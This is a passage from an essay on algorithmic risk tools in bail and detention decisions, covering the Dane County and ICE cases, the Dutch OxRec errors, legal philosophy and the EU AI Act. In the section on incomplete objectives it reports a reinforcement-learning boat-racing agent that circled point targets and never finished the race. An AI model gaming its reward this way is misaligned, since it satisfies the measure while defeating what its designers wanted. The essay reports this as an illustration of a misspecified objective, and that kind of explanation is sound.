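A second team analysed the same trial to find out whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the interim data, which cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The article is newer than the final report but uses less of the trial data, and it presents the results as an illustration of its method.

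Randomisation solved part of the problem of unobserved outcomes. Suppose 1,000 hearings take place with the tool and 1,000 without it. With the tool, 560 people receive a signature bond and commit no new crime, compared with 580 without it. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, so the tool must have caused about 20 more of them to receive cash bail. This calculation gives the difference in false positives between the groups, but not the number in either group.

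By this method, showing the judge the PSA's recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. Without seeing them, the judge disagreed with the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the table alone. No hearing in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range for each result. Even so, the table would clearly have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people than the judge did. They then varied how bad they assumed a needless cash bail was relative to missing a new crime. The judge did better whenever a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that, they could not tell which did better, and the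 results did not favour the table at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

This tests the recommendation, which depends on the county's table as well as the PSA's scores. A milder table might have done better with the same scores. But the best rule the researchers found for when to show a judge the PSA lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point. That rule would show the PSA only in extreme cases, with relatively high scores on both scales and the violence flag. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it was harsher than the judge too. Much stronger models now exist, but they would have only the same nine facts to use.

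An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect. It found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It concluded that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes serious enough. That depends on the error-cost ratio, which the county had built into its table without stating it.

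Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated large gains in New York, but they assumed a court that always followed the algorithm, and no court in these studies did.

### An agency that removed "release"

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the output of its own tool much more drastically. The agency can hold people in civil detention while an immigration court decides whether to deport them, under rules that differ from those of the Bail Reform Act. The law lets officers release many of these people at their discretion, but a regulation requires the person to show that she poses no danger and is likely to attend her hearings. She can later ask an immigration judge to review the officer's decision.

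From 2013, officers used a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which rated each person's flight risk and danger. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, it could at first recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The complaint says ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of the tool, dates the second change to 5 June 2017. After that, the program could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor.

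Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018) quotes a Reuters report in which an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the tool's "release" recommendation but said staff could override the tool. Accounts conflict on bond. A statement quoted in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* says that the program could still make recommendations about it.

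The best figures come from federal judge Alvin Hellerstein's 2020 ruling in the New York case *Velesaca v. Decker*. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. Their expert, David Hausman, analysed agency records that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. He concluded that ICE appeared to have made both changes to the tool, and he compared decisions before and after the second change.

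| Decisions by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Bond set, all cases | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Released or bond set, low flight risk and low danger | 409 of 874 (47%) | 12 of 322 (4%) |
| Detained without bond, low flight risk and low danger | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

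The government denied that the policy existed. A senior ICE official in New York said officers still considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or a pending charge. A change in whom ICE arrested could explain part of the fall in the first two rows. It does not explain the last two well, because they cover only people whom the agency's tool rated low on both risks.

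Hellerstein found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply practices stricter than those it used before 6 June 2017. The ruling was preliminary, made before a full trial. The government did not argue that a blanket policy would be lawful, so the dispute was almost entirely about whether one existed.

From June 2017, ICE still calculated flight risk and danger, but even the lowest possible scores could no longer produce a recommendation to release. Neither the statute nor the regulation had changed. In the earlier formula, this is equivalent to setting the weight on detention to zero for everyone the program did not refer to a supervisor.

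The change to the tool caused at most part of the fall in releases. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of cases from 2013 to 2019, found that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office and four months before ICE altered the tool. On this account, the new version formalised what officers were already doing. This makes it hard to accept Above the Law's claim that the change caused detentions to triple in 2017, especially as the administration was also arresting more people.

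The officers' power to override the tool offered little protection. The ACLU's complaint alleged that the New York office treated a recommendation to detain as practically binding, and that supervisors almost always ordered detention in the cases referred to them. In December 2020 the plaintiffs asked Hellerstein to enforce the order. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* says an ICE official revealed that the agency was still using the altered tool. It also says the 2017 version rated long-standing residents as high risks. If so, the people it still rated low risk had passed a stricter test than before, which makes their 96% detention rate more striking. These are the plaintiffs' claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government withdrew an appeal against the order in October 2020, and the two sides held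 settlement talks in 2021. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

### Scores that were wrong for seven years

ICE altered its recommendations deliberately, whereas in the Netherlands programming mistakes in a tool called OxRec put people in the wrong risk category without anyone noticing. The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and convicted people, used OxRec from 2018 to estimate the risk of reoffending. The tool converts thirteen facts about a person into a probability and a label of low, medium or high risk. Staff may depart from the label if they give reasons.

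The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so it underestimated the risk of detainees and overestimated the risk of everyone else it assessed. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the correct 0.571. Both mistakes had been present since the tool was introduced.

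Other problems came from how the service had adapted the tool, which its developers had fitted to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch version defined eleven of the thirteen inputs differently. It treated everybody as having no severe mental illness, even people who had one. To avoid using migration background, it gave every person 30.75% of the weight that the original gave to migrants, because migrants made up that share of the Swedish prisoners.

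The inspectorate ran the possible combinations of inputs through the faulty and corrected versions. The label for general reoffending was wrong in about 21% of cases (too low in 14% and too high in 7%), and the label for violent reoffending was wrong in about 6%. These cases were simulated, so the share of real people with a wrong label may have been different.

Staff were badly placed to catch mistakes in OxRec's results. The inspectorate found that the service had not explained the tool well enough for them to judge when a result was unreliable. Staff also heard in an internal podcast that their judgement without the tool was no better than tossing a coin. Their power to depart from OxRec's label was supposed to protect people from its errors, but an employee who believed the podcast would have had little reason to trust her doubts about a label.

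The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, but it intends to resume after further improvements. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the responsible minister told parliament that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had changed any advice, let alone a court's decision, because staff had always combined the label with their own judgement. That judgement may also have limited the damage.

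### Whether courts should adopt the tools or abandon them

The law professor Christopher Slobogin defends risk assessment in *Just Algorithms* (2021). He argues that without a tool, judges still predict who is dangerous, but inconsistently and by standards nobody can inspect. A valid tool can show that many of the people they would jail pose little risk. The tool restrains judges if the law lets them detain only people above a stated probability and does not let them ignore the result on instinct. A defendant can also challenge a published formula in a way that he cannot challenge a judge's intuition.

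Rambachan's finding that at least a fifth of New York's busiest judges made systematic mistakes supports the first part of this argument. The Virginia and Texas studies suggest that combining a score with a lenient table or release policy can increase releases. The results from Kentucky and Dane County provide less support, though Slobogin could answer that neither place tested a binding limit. Judges in both places could disregard the tool, as Virginia's sentencing judges did in more than half of the cases where theirs recommended diversion. Still, a binding version of Dane County's table would have imposed more needless cash bail, so whether a binding table restrains detention depends on who writes it and how cautious they are.

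Many civil-rights organisations think the tools make detention look scientific. In 2018, more than 100 of them joined a statement organised by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights opposing the tools' use in pretrial decisions. They argue that scores built on arrests carry the effects of unequal policing into court, where a number can appear neutral and discourage a judge from looking closely at the person. Once the tools are in place, officials can also use them to jail more people. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support in 2020.

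ICE's tool is the best evidence for abandoning such tools. After June 2017, an officer who detained a low-risk person could point to a computer's recommendation, even though the agency had made any other substantive recommendation impossible. The Dutch podcast shows how an organisation can teach its staff to defer to a score. But Dane County's tool did not increase days in jail or racial disparities. Abandoning the tool would not have stopped ICE's officers from detaining people either, since they began refusing release while the program still recommended it. Hausman also needed the program's risk ratings to show that the office was detaining people rated low risk.

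The two sides disagree less about how to design the tools than about whether to use them. For places that insist on using a tool, the 2018 statement says it must never recommend detention. If the tool does not recommend immediate release, it should recommend a hearing with a lawyer and full procedural safeguards. By contrast, ICE's program after 2017 could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, but could never recommend release. In the invented county, the statement's rule would change the recommendation from "detention" to "hearing" for all 110 people in the amended table, and prosecutors would have to prove the case for holding each of them.

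## What an objective function leaves out of the law

The civil-rights groups that signed the 2018 statement wanted tools to recommend a hearing instead of detention. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons to doubt that designers could make the hearing unnecessary by adding a term to the objective for everything a judge looks for there. Most of these reasons would still apply if the tool had complete data and predicted offences perfectly.

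### The purpose behind a threshold

The same detention threshold can serve different purposes. *Smart Justice?* (Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann, 2025) compares American bail reforms since the 1960s with three models of criminal justice. In the retributive model, drawn from the legal scholar Herbert Packer, courts exist to establish guilt for past crimes and punish the guilty. In the actuarial model, described by the criminologists Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon, officials sort people by statistical risk and manage them as efficiently as they can. In the preventive model of Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, the state may restrain people to prevent serious harm, but only within limits that respect their liberty.

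In the 1960s, the Vera Foundation in New York developed an early bail tool that scored defendants' ties to their community to predict whether they would come to court. Its purpose was to free people who could not afford bail. Wenzelburger and colleagues think it best fits the due process side of Packer's model. Today's tools mostly assess danger, and they fit the actuarial and preventive models equally well, because both models recommend jailing high-risk people and releasing low-risk ones.

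The two models give different answers when jail becomes cheaper to run. Suppose a county sets its detention price at 0.10, with 0.07 for the cost of running the jail and 0.03 for the harm to the person held. A new building then cuts the running cost to 0.01, so the price falls to 0.04. The 300 people in group B of the invented population, whose risk is 5%, are now worth detaining. This result is right under the actuarial model, since they were free only because jail was expensive, but wrong under the preventive model, because nothing about them or their right to liberty has changed.

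A designer could guard against this by giving the loss of liberty a large weight in the objective, but enough prevented offences would still outweigh it.

### Prohibitions and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously. The first, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", treats violations as bad outcomes to be minimised. The second treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

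Suppose a judge has no legal ground to hold a man accused of burglary. She has good reason to believe that if she releases him, the newspapers will attack her, and two colleagues, afraid of similar attacks, will each jail somebody else without grounds. An objective that minimises unwarranted detentions favours jailing the man, because that leads to one such detention instead of two. A side constraint would forbid her to jail anyone without legal grounds, so she would have to release him even if more unwarranted detentions followed.

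Nozick's first premise is that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to one person does not make up for a sacrifice imposed on another. If the judge jails the man, two strangers gain and he only loses. The second premise is that a right protects people from being used in this way. Any objective that adds up violations across people permits the trade, so it cannot express the right.

A constraint can block the trade if it applies to the order itself, so that this court may not detain this person without grounds, whatever other courts do afterwards. If the designer instead requires the county's total number of unwarranted detentions to be zero, neither option complies, since jailing the man leads to one and releasing him leads to two. The optimiser will then find no solution or, if it is set to come as close to zero as possible, choose to jail the man.

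Consequentialists find such a rule puzzling because, if unwarranted detention is so bad, it seems wrong to forbid an act that would reduce the total amount of it. The usual answer is that the judge is responsible for her own orders and her colleagues are responsible for theirs. That answer is more convincing when the alternative is two later detentions than when it is two thousand, and Nozick left open whether a constraint could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

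Uncertainty causes more trouble in practice. Suppose a court orders 200 detentions, each with a 2% chance of resting on false evidence, perhaps because a witness lied. The court should expect four such detentions, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A constraint that allows no chance of error would forbid detention altogether. If the constraint allows a 2% chance in each case, somebody has to choose that figure by weighing wrongful detentions against missed offences. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute prohibitions in 2006. They also pointed out that two acts can each stay within such a limit but exceed it when taken together. For example, two detentions that each have a 2% chance of error have almost a 4% chance of including at least one mistake.

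The legal meaning of "unwarranted" avoids part of this problem, because it depends on the evidence and procedure available to the judge. If a convincing liar deceives a careful judge, the detention is a misfortune, but the judge has not broken the rule. She can be fairly sure of complying, except when it is unclear whether the evidence is strong enough. The legislature still has to weigh errors when it decides how strong the evidence must be. After that, a hard constraint can stop a court from lowering the standard in one person's case for someone else's benefit. That answers Nozick's objection to trading, but the legislature still sets the standard by the kind of weighing he distrusted.

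American law accepts only part of Nozick's view. *Salerno* allows the state to jail a dangerous person to protect others, which a strict believer in side constraints might reject. But it does not allow detention without the required findings, however much safer that would make others.

### An accused person as a responsible agent

The law professor Sandra Mayson explains in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that the Supreme Court treats the presumption of innocence as a rule about who must prove what at a criminal trial, with no specific application before then. A judge who detains a defendant as dangerous is jailing someone for a crime that has not happened, but she makes no finding of guilt, so she doesn't directly contradict the presumption.

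The moral objection goes further. A responsible adult can choose to obey the law right up to the moment she breaks it, and criminal law ordinarily requires courts to wait for her choice. On a view that the philosopher R. A. Duff and others have defended, a court that jails her beforehand because she will probably choose badly treats her, in Mayson's words, as "less than autonomous". If the objection is right, danger doesn't belong in the objective at all, however heavily it penalises detention. Quarantine is not a counterexample, because a person with an infectious disease cannot choose to stop being infectious.

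But a choice can be both predictable and free. A 40% risk for group D means that about 20 of its 50 members would choose to commit a violent offence and 30 would choose not to. People lock their doors against burglars without doubting that burglars have free will. However, unlike a locked door, which does not affect passers-by who would never have tried it, jail would greatly harm those 30 people.

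The objection is weaker for flight than for danger. A defendant, unlike other people, has a duty to stand trial, and holding her may be the only way to complete the process that decides whether she is guilty. Mayson finds a similar distinction in the Supreme Court's decisions on searches. On this reading, the needs of the prosecution can justify special intrusions on defendants, such as searches for weapons at an arrest, but preventing unrelated crimes is not one of those needs.

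Mayson rejects the absolute objection and believes that some level of risk can justify detention, but asks why that level should be lower for defendants than for everyone else. Suppose a state used a risk tool at its motor vehicle offices to search criminal records, without any interview, and briefly jailed visitors who had at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Florida's pretrial tool reports a 16% chance for its high-risk defendants. Most people would presumably object to jailing the motorists, so anyone who accepts jailing the defendants needs to explain what difference the charge makes.

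A charge is often evidence of danger, but the risk estimate already includes that evidence. Pointing to the charge therefore does not answer Mayson, who compares people whose risk is equal after everything has been counted.

Another answer is that the defendant is probably guilty and has therefore lost some protection against restraint. The state would be relying on guilt it has not proved, and fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. It would also have to decide how much restraint each charge justifies, even though some shoplifters are more dangerous than some murderers.

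Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that because the state already has the defendant in custody, it is responsible for what he does if it releases him. Mayson replies with the case of a nurse who leaves quarantine and commits an assault the following week. Nobody blames the state for releasing her, because it had no right to keep her. Release makes the state responsible only if it was entitled to hold the person, which is the point in dispute.

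Detaining defendants is slightly cheaper than detaining other people, since the police have already found them. Using published cost estimates, Mayson calculates that holding ten defendants until trial costs $403,000 and holding ten other people for as long costs $412,000. If each person has a 10% risk of committing an aggravated assault, detaining either group prevents one assault, which would cost society about $120,000, so neither detention is worthwhile on these figures. The break-even risk is 33.6% for defendants and 34.4% for others, a difference far too small for any current tool to detect.

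Mayson concludes that the level of risk needed to detain a defendant should be the same as the level that would justify detaining someone who has not been accused of a crime. A county could use this *parity principle* to test its own objective. Suppose that 2,000 residents who face no charge have the same 16% risk as group C. If the objective counts each detention as equal to 0.10 offences, jailing them all would prevent 320 offences and subtract 200, for a net gain of 120. If the county's lawmakers would never do this, they think either that detention is worse than 0.10 implies or that being charged matters in a way this number does not reflect.

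Perhaps the best defence of treating defendants differently is that requiring a charge restricts the state. If officials could jail anybody above a threshold, everyone's freedom would depend on a database. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the law should leave people alone until they choose to break it, so that they can plan their lives around its penalties. A rule that requires a charge comes close to this, although the police also arrest innocent people. But the rule's value to people who are never charged does not justify jailing those who are. The parity principle is awkward too, because a legislature could satisfy it by jailing the motorists. Mayson proposes that severe restraint of anybody should require at least a substantial likelihood of serious violence within six months. The proposal leaves open whether "substantial" means 5%, 30% or 60%.

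### Evidence about a person and evidence about a group

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. The standard of proof in most civil cases is the balance of probabilities. Ross writes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that people commonly take this to mean "more likely than not". The chance that this man did not pay is 50.1%, so he should apparently lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had paid.

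Most people think the man should win. In this *proof paradox*, the probability meets the standard, yet the claim seems unproved. The paradox persists at higher probabilities. If 950 people had climbed the fence, the chance that he did would be 95%, which is above the 91% that Kaplan's formula gives for a criminal conviction. Many people would still refuse to convict a man just for being in the crowd.

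Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1986 that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the particular act, as a witness's memory does if she saw a man climb the fence to avoid paying for entry. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 asking whether the evidence would have been different if he had paid. A reliable witness would probably not have accused him, but the takings would have been practically the same. The three also argued that if a court punishes people for being in a mostly dishonest crowd, paying does not protect anyone, so people have less reason to pay.

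The argument against risk scores is that a court may take away a person's liberty only on evidence about her, and a score is evidence about other people with similar records, so a score alone can never be enough. Ashworth and Zedner reach a similar conclusion. Wenzelburger and colleagues report that they want any finding of danger to be "a judgement of this person as an individual", with rights of challenge and appeal.

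This demand is hard to meet in prediction, because an offence that has not happened cannot cause a memory or leave a fingerprint. Taken literally, Thomson's test would exclude all evidence of future crime. Even a threat is evidence of danger only because people who threaten to commit an offence are more likely than others to commit it. A judge who relies on a threat is therefore also generalising, usually from less data than a tool has.

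Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's question applies better here. If a man had no plan to attack his neighbour, he probably would not have bought a gun and told his brother what it was for. His age and past convictions would be the same whether he had a plan or not. Evidence of a present intention therefore differs from membership of a risk group, even though both involve generalisation. The point about incentives also applies. A man can avoid making threats, but if a court jails him because of his age and record, behaving well this year gains him little.

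The reluctance to convict on statistics may have more to do with blame than with evidence. A guilty verdict condemns someone for a particular act, and it seems insulting to condemn him because of the group he was in. *Salerno* classed detention for danger as regulation, which is not supposed to condemn anyone, and people accept statistical grounds for quarantining a whole planeload of passengers. If detention before trial carried no blame, the proof paradox would give little reason to reject scores, but someone held for a month among convicted prisoners may feel that it does carry blame.

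Another approach is to ask how well the evidence supports the estimate. Jellema notes that some legal systems set two standards, one for how probable the future crime must be and one for how sure the court must be of that probability. Suppose two men each have an estimated risk of 30%. The first man's estimate comes from 10,000 people with similar records. The second man's comes from an informant. His risk is 60% if she is honest and close to zero if she is lying, and the judge has no idea which. An objective based on expected offences treats the men alike. Requiring the court to be sure of the probability would protect the second man until prosecutors showed that the informant was reliable.

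The first man's risk is the better established of the two because it rests on data about so many other people, which reverses the usual complaint about statistics. Requiring evidence about the individual can therefore conflict with requiring well-supported estimates. A court might reasonably insist on both before jailing anyone, but it would then detain far fewer people than a 30% threshold suggests.

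### "Reasonably assure" and incomplete objectives

The example of Dana and Eric assumed that "reasonably assure" allows at most a 20% risk of missing court, but the Bail Reform Act does not specify a figure. A judge might accept a 20% chance that an accused shoplifter will oversleep but not a 20% chance that an accused murderer will leave the country. A designer could write a different limit for each kind of case, but would soon meet a case that fits none of them.

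Legal language has what Hart called *open texture*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot remove such doubts in advance because they do not know every combination of facts that will arise and have not decided what they want in situations they have never imagined. For example, when Congress wrote "reasonably assure" in 1984, no one could yet send a defendant a text message about a court date.

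Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, find the same problem in the objectives that designers give to AI systems. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what should happen in every circumstance. Hardly any contract is complete, because people cannot foresee everything or verify every fact, and drafting takes time. They argue that errors in an AI system's objective have similar causes and are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input and output.

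Incomplete contracts still work because courts and customs fill their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. A vase stands in her path. The contract has no term about vases, but she walks round it because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

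A formula that counts prevented offences and subtracts a penalty for each detention is like the worker's contract without the customs around it. Suppose the only witness to a threat admits during the hearing that she invented it. A judge knows at once that this matters, but the estimate in the formula stays the same unless somebody has provided a way to change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that can consult outside rules and norms as people do, because they think writing a community's values into a system beforehand is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

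A gap in an objective does more damage when people are trying to score well on that objective. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. A common version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a court releases 800 of its 1,000 defendants. Of these, 100 have a 50% chance of missing a hearing and 700 have a 10% chance, so the court should expect 120 missed hearings, or 15%. The legislature decides that "reasonably assure" means a rate of no more than 10%. The court could reach the target in at least three ways:

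| Response | People released | Missed hearings recorded | Recorded rate | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 120 | 15% | – |
| Send reminders that prevent a third of absences | 800 | 80 | 10% | 40 more people attend |
| Jail the 100 people most likely to be absent | 700 | 70 | 10% | 100 more people in jail |
| Wait a day before recording an absence, by which time 40 people have come in | 800 | 80 | 10% | None |

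Before the target was set, the rate was a reasonable guide to how well the court got people to attend. Afterwards, a rate of 10% could reflect better attendance, more detention or slower paperwork. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar problem in software. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system scored highly by circling point-scoring targets and never finished the race.

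Sometimes the remedy is to stop rewarding a measure rather than to make it more precise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. For courts, this is a reason not to reward judges for reducing missed offences, because judges could earn the reward by detaining more people, and nobody can count the needless detentions.

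Open-ended legal language has drawbacks too. The judges whom Monahan and Silver surveyed disagreed widely about how much risk justifies confinement, and a defendant gains little from flexible language if the outcome depends on which judge he gets. A fixed limit of 20% would at least treat similar people alike. A designer could also train a system on thousands of past rulings to estimate what judges mean by "reasonably assure", which would probably settle most routine cases. But past rulings give less guidance when a court has a new kind of supervision to consider, and they repeat earlier judges' mistakes. The economics of contracts offers another reason to leave some terms open. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, people sometimes do this deliberately because they expect a court to know more when a dispute arises than they know when they sign.

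### Limits outside the objective

A legislature can accept that its formula is incomplete and enforce some limits separately, through hearings, written reasons, appeals and bans on particular uses. The objective can account for part of the case for a hearing. Suppose a man has an estimated risk of 16%, and a witness says that he recently threatened someone. She is equally likely to be right or wrong. If she is right, his risk is 31%, and if she is wrong, it is 1%. If the objective subtracts 0.10 for each detention, jailing him without a hearing gains 0.06. If a hearing would reveal the truth, the court would jail him half the time, gaining 0.21, and release him the other half, for an average gain of 0.105. The hearing is therefore worth 0.045, minus the cost of holding it.

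If the witness could only move his risk to 14% or 18%, the hearing would not affect the decision, so the objective would assign it no value. The court would still owe him a hearing under the Bail Reform Act. Movva (2021) points out in *Fairness Deconstructed* that people judge fairness largely by how a decision was made, while formal fairness measures are based only on a tool's inputs and outputs. A defendant who had no chance to answer the case against him has grounds for complaint even if the result was right.

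Written reasons give the defence something specific to challenge. If a judge writes that a curfew would not work because the defendant broke one last month, his lawyer can show that the report of the breach concerned somebody else, and an appeals court can correct the order. If the judge writes only that the defendant's risk score was 5, the lawyer can check the arithmetic but has little else to dispute.

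These protections depend on officials who take them seriously. ICE's New York office said it considered every case individually while it was releasing fewer than 2% of the people it arrested. Appeals also take time, and the detained person stays in jail until they are decided. An outside limit is most useful when someone with no stake in the original decision can enforce it quickly, and when it is clear enough that officials cannot satisfy it with boilerplate wording.

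A ban can be clearer than a duty to consider each person. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. It also prohibits selling such a system or putting it into service for this purpose. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

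The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's prohibitions became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the prohibitions first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two new prohibited practices, on sexual images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. The wording on crime prediction stayed the same.

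The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses that the ban in Article 5 does not cover all crime prediction. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission also excludes predictions about places from the ban, unless someone uses the location data to profile a person. Software that sends patrols to particular streets therefore remains lawful under Article 5, although the arrests that follow can raise the risk scores of people who live there. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment.

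The scope of the EU's ban depends heavily on the word "solely". Mayson's motor vehicle office would probably break the rule, because it would jail people on the basis of their records alone. A court that used the same calculation for a defendant would probably not, if the police had verifiable evidence against him and a judge considered more than the score. The EU thus distinguishes accused people from everyone else, a distinction that Mayson argues has no clear moral basis. The rule protects most of the population from being detained on their records alone. It protects defendants less, because a judge who adds a brief assessment of her own to a high score may thereby take the decision outside the ban.

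The AI Act regulates tools outside the ban through its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes policing and the courts. Until then, a European defendant who wants to challenge a risk score must rely mainly on other law, such as data protection rules and the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights.
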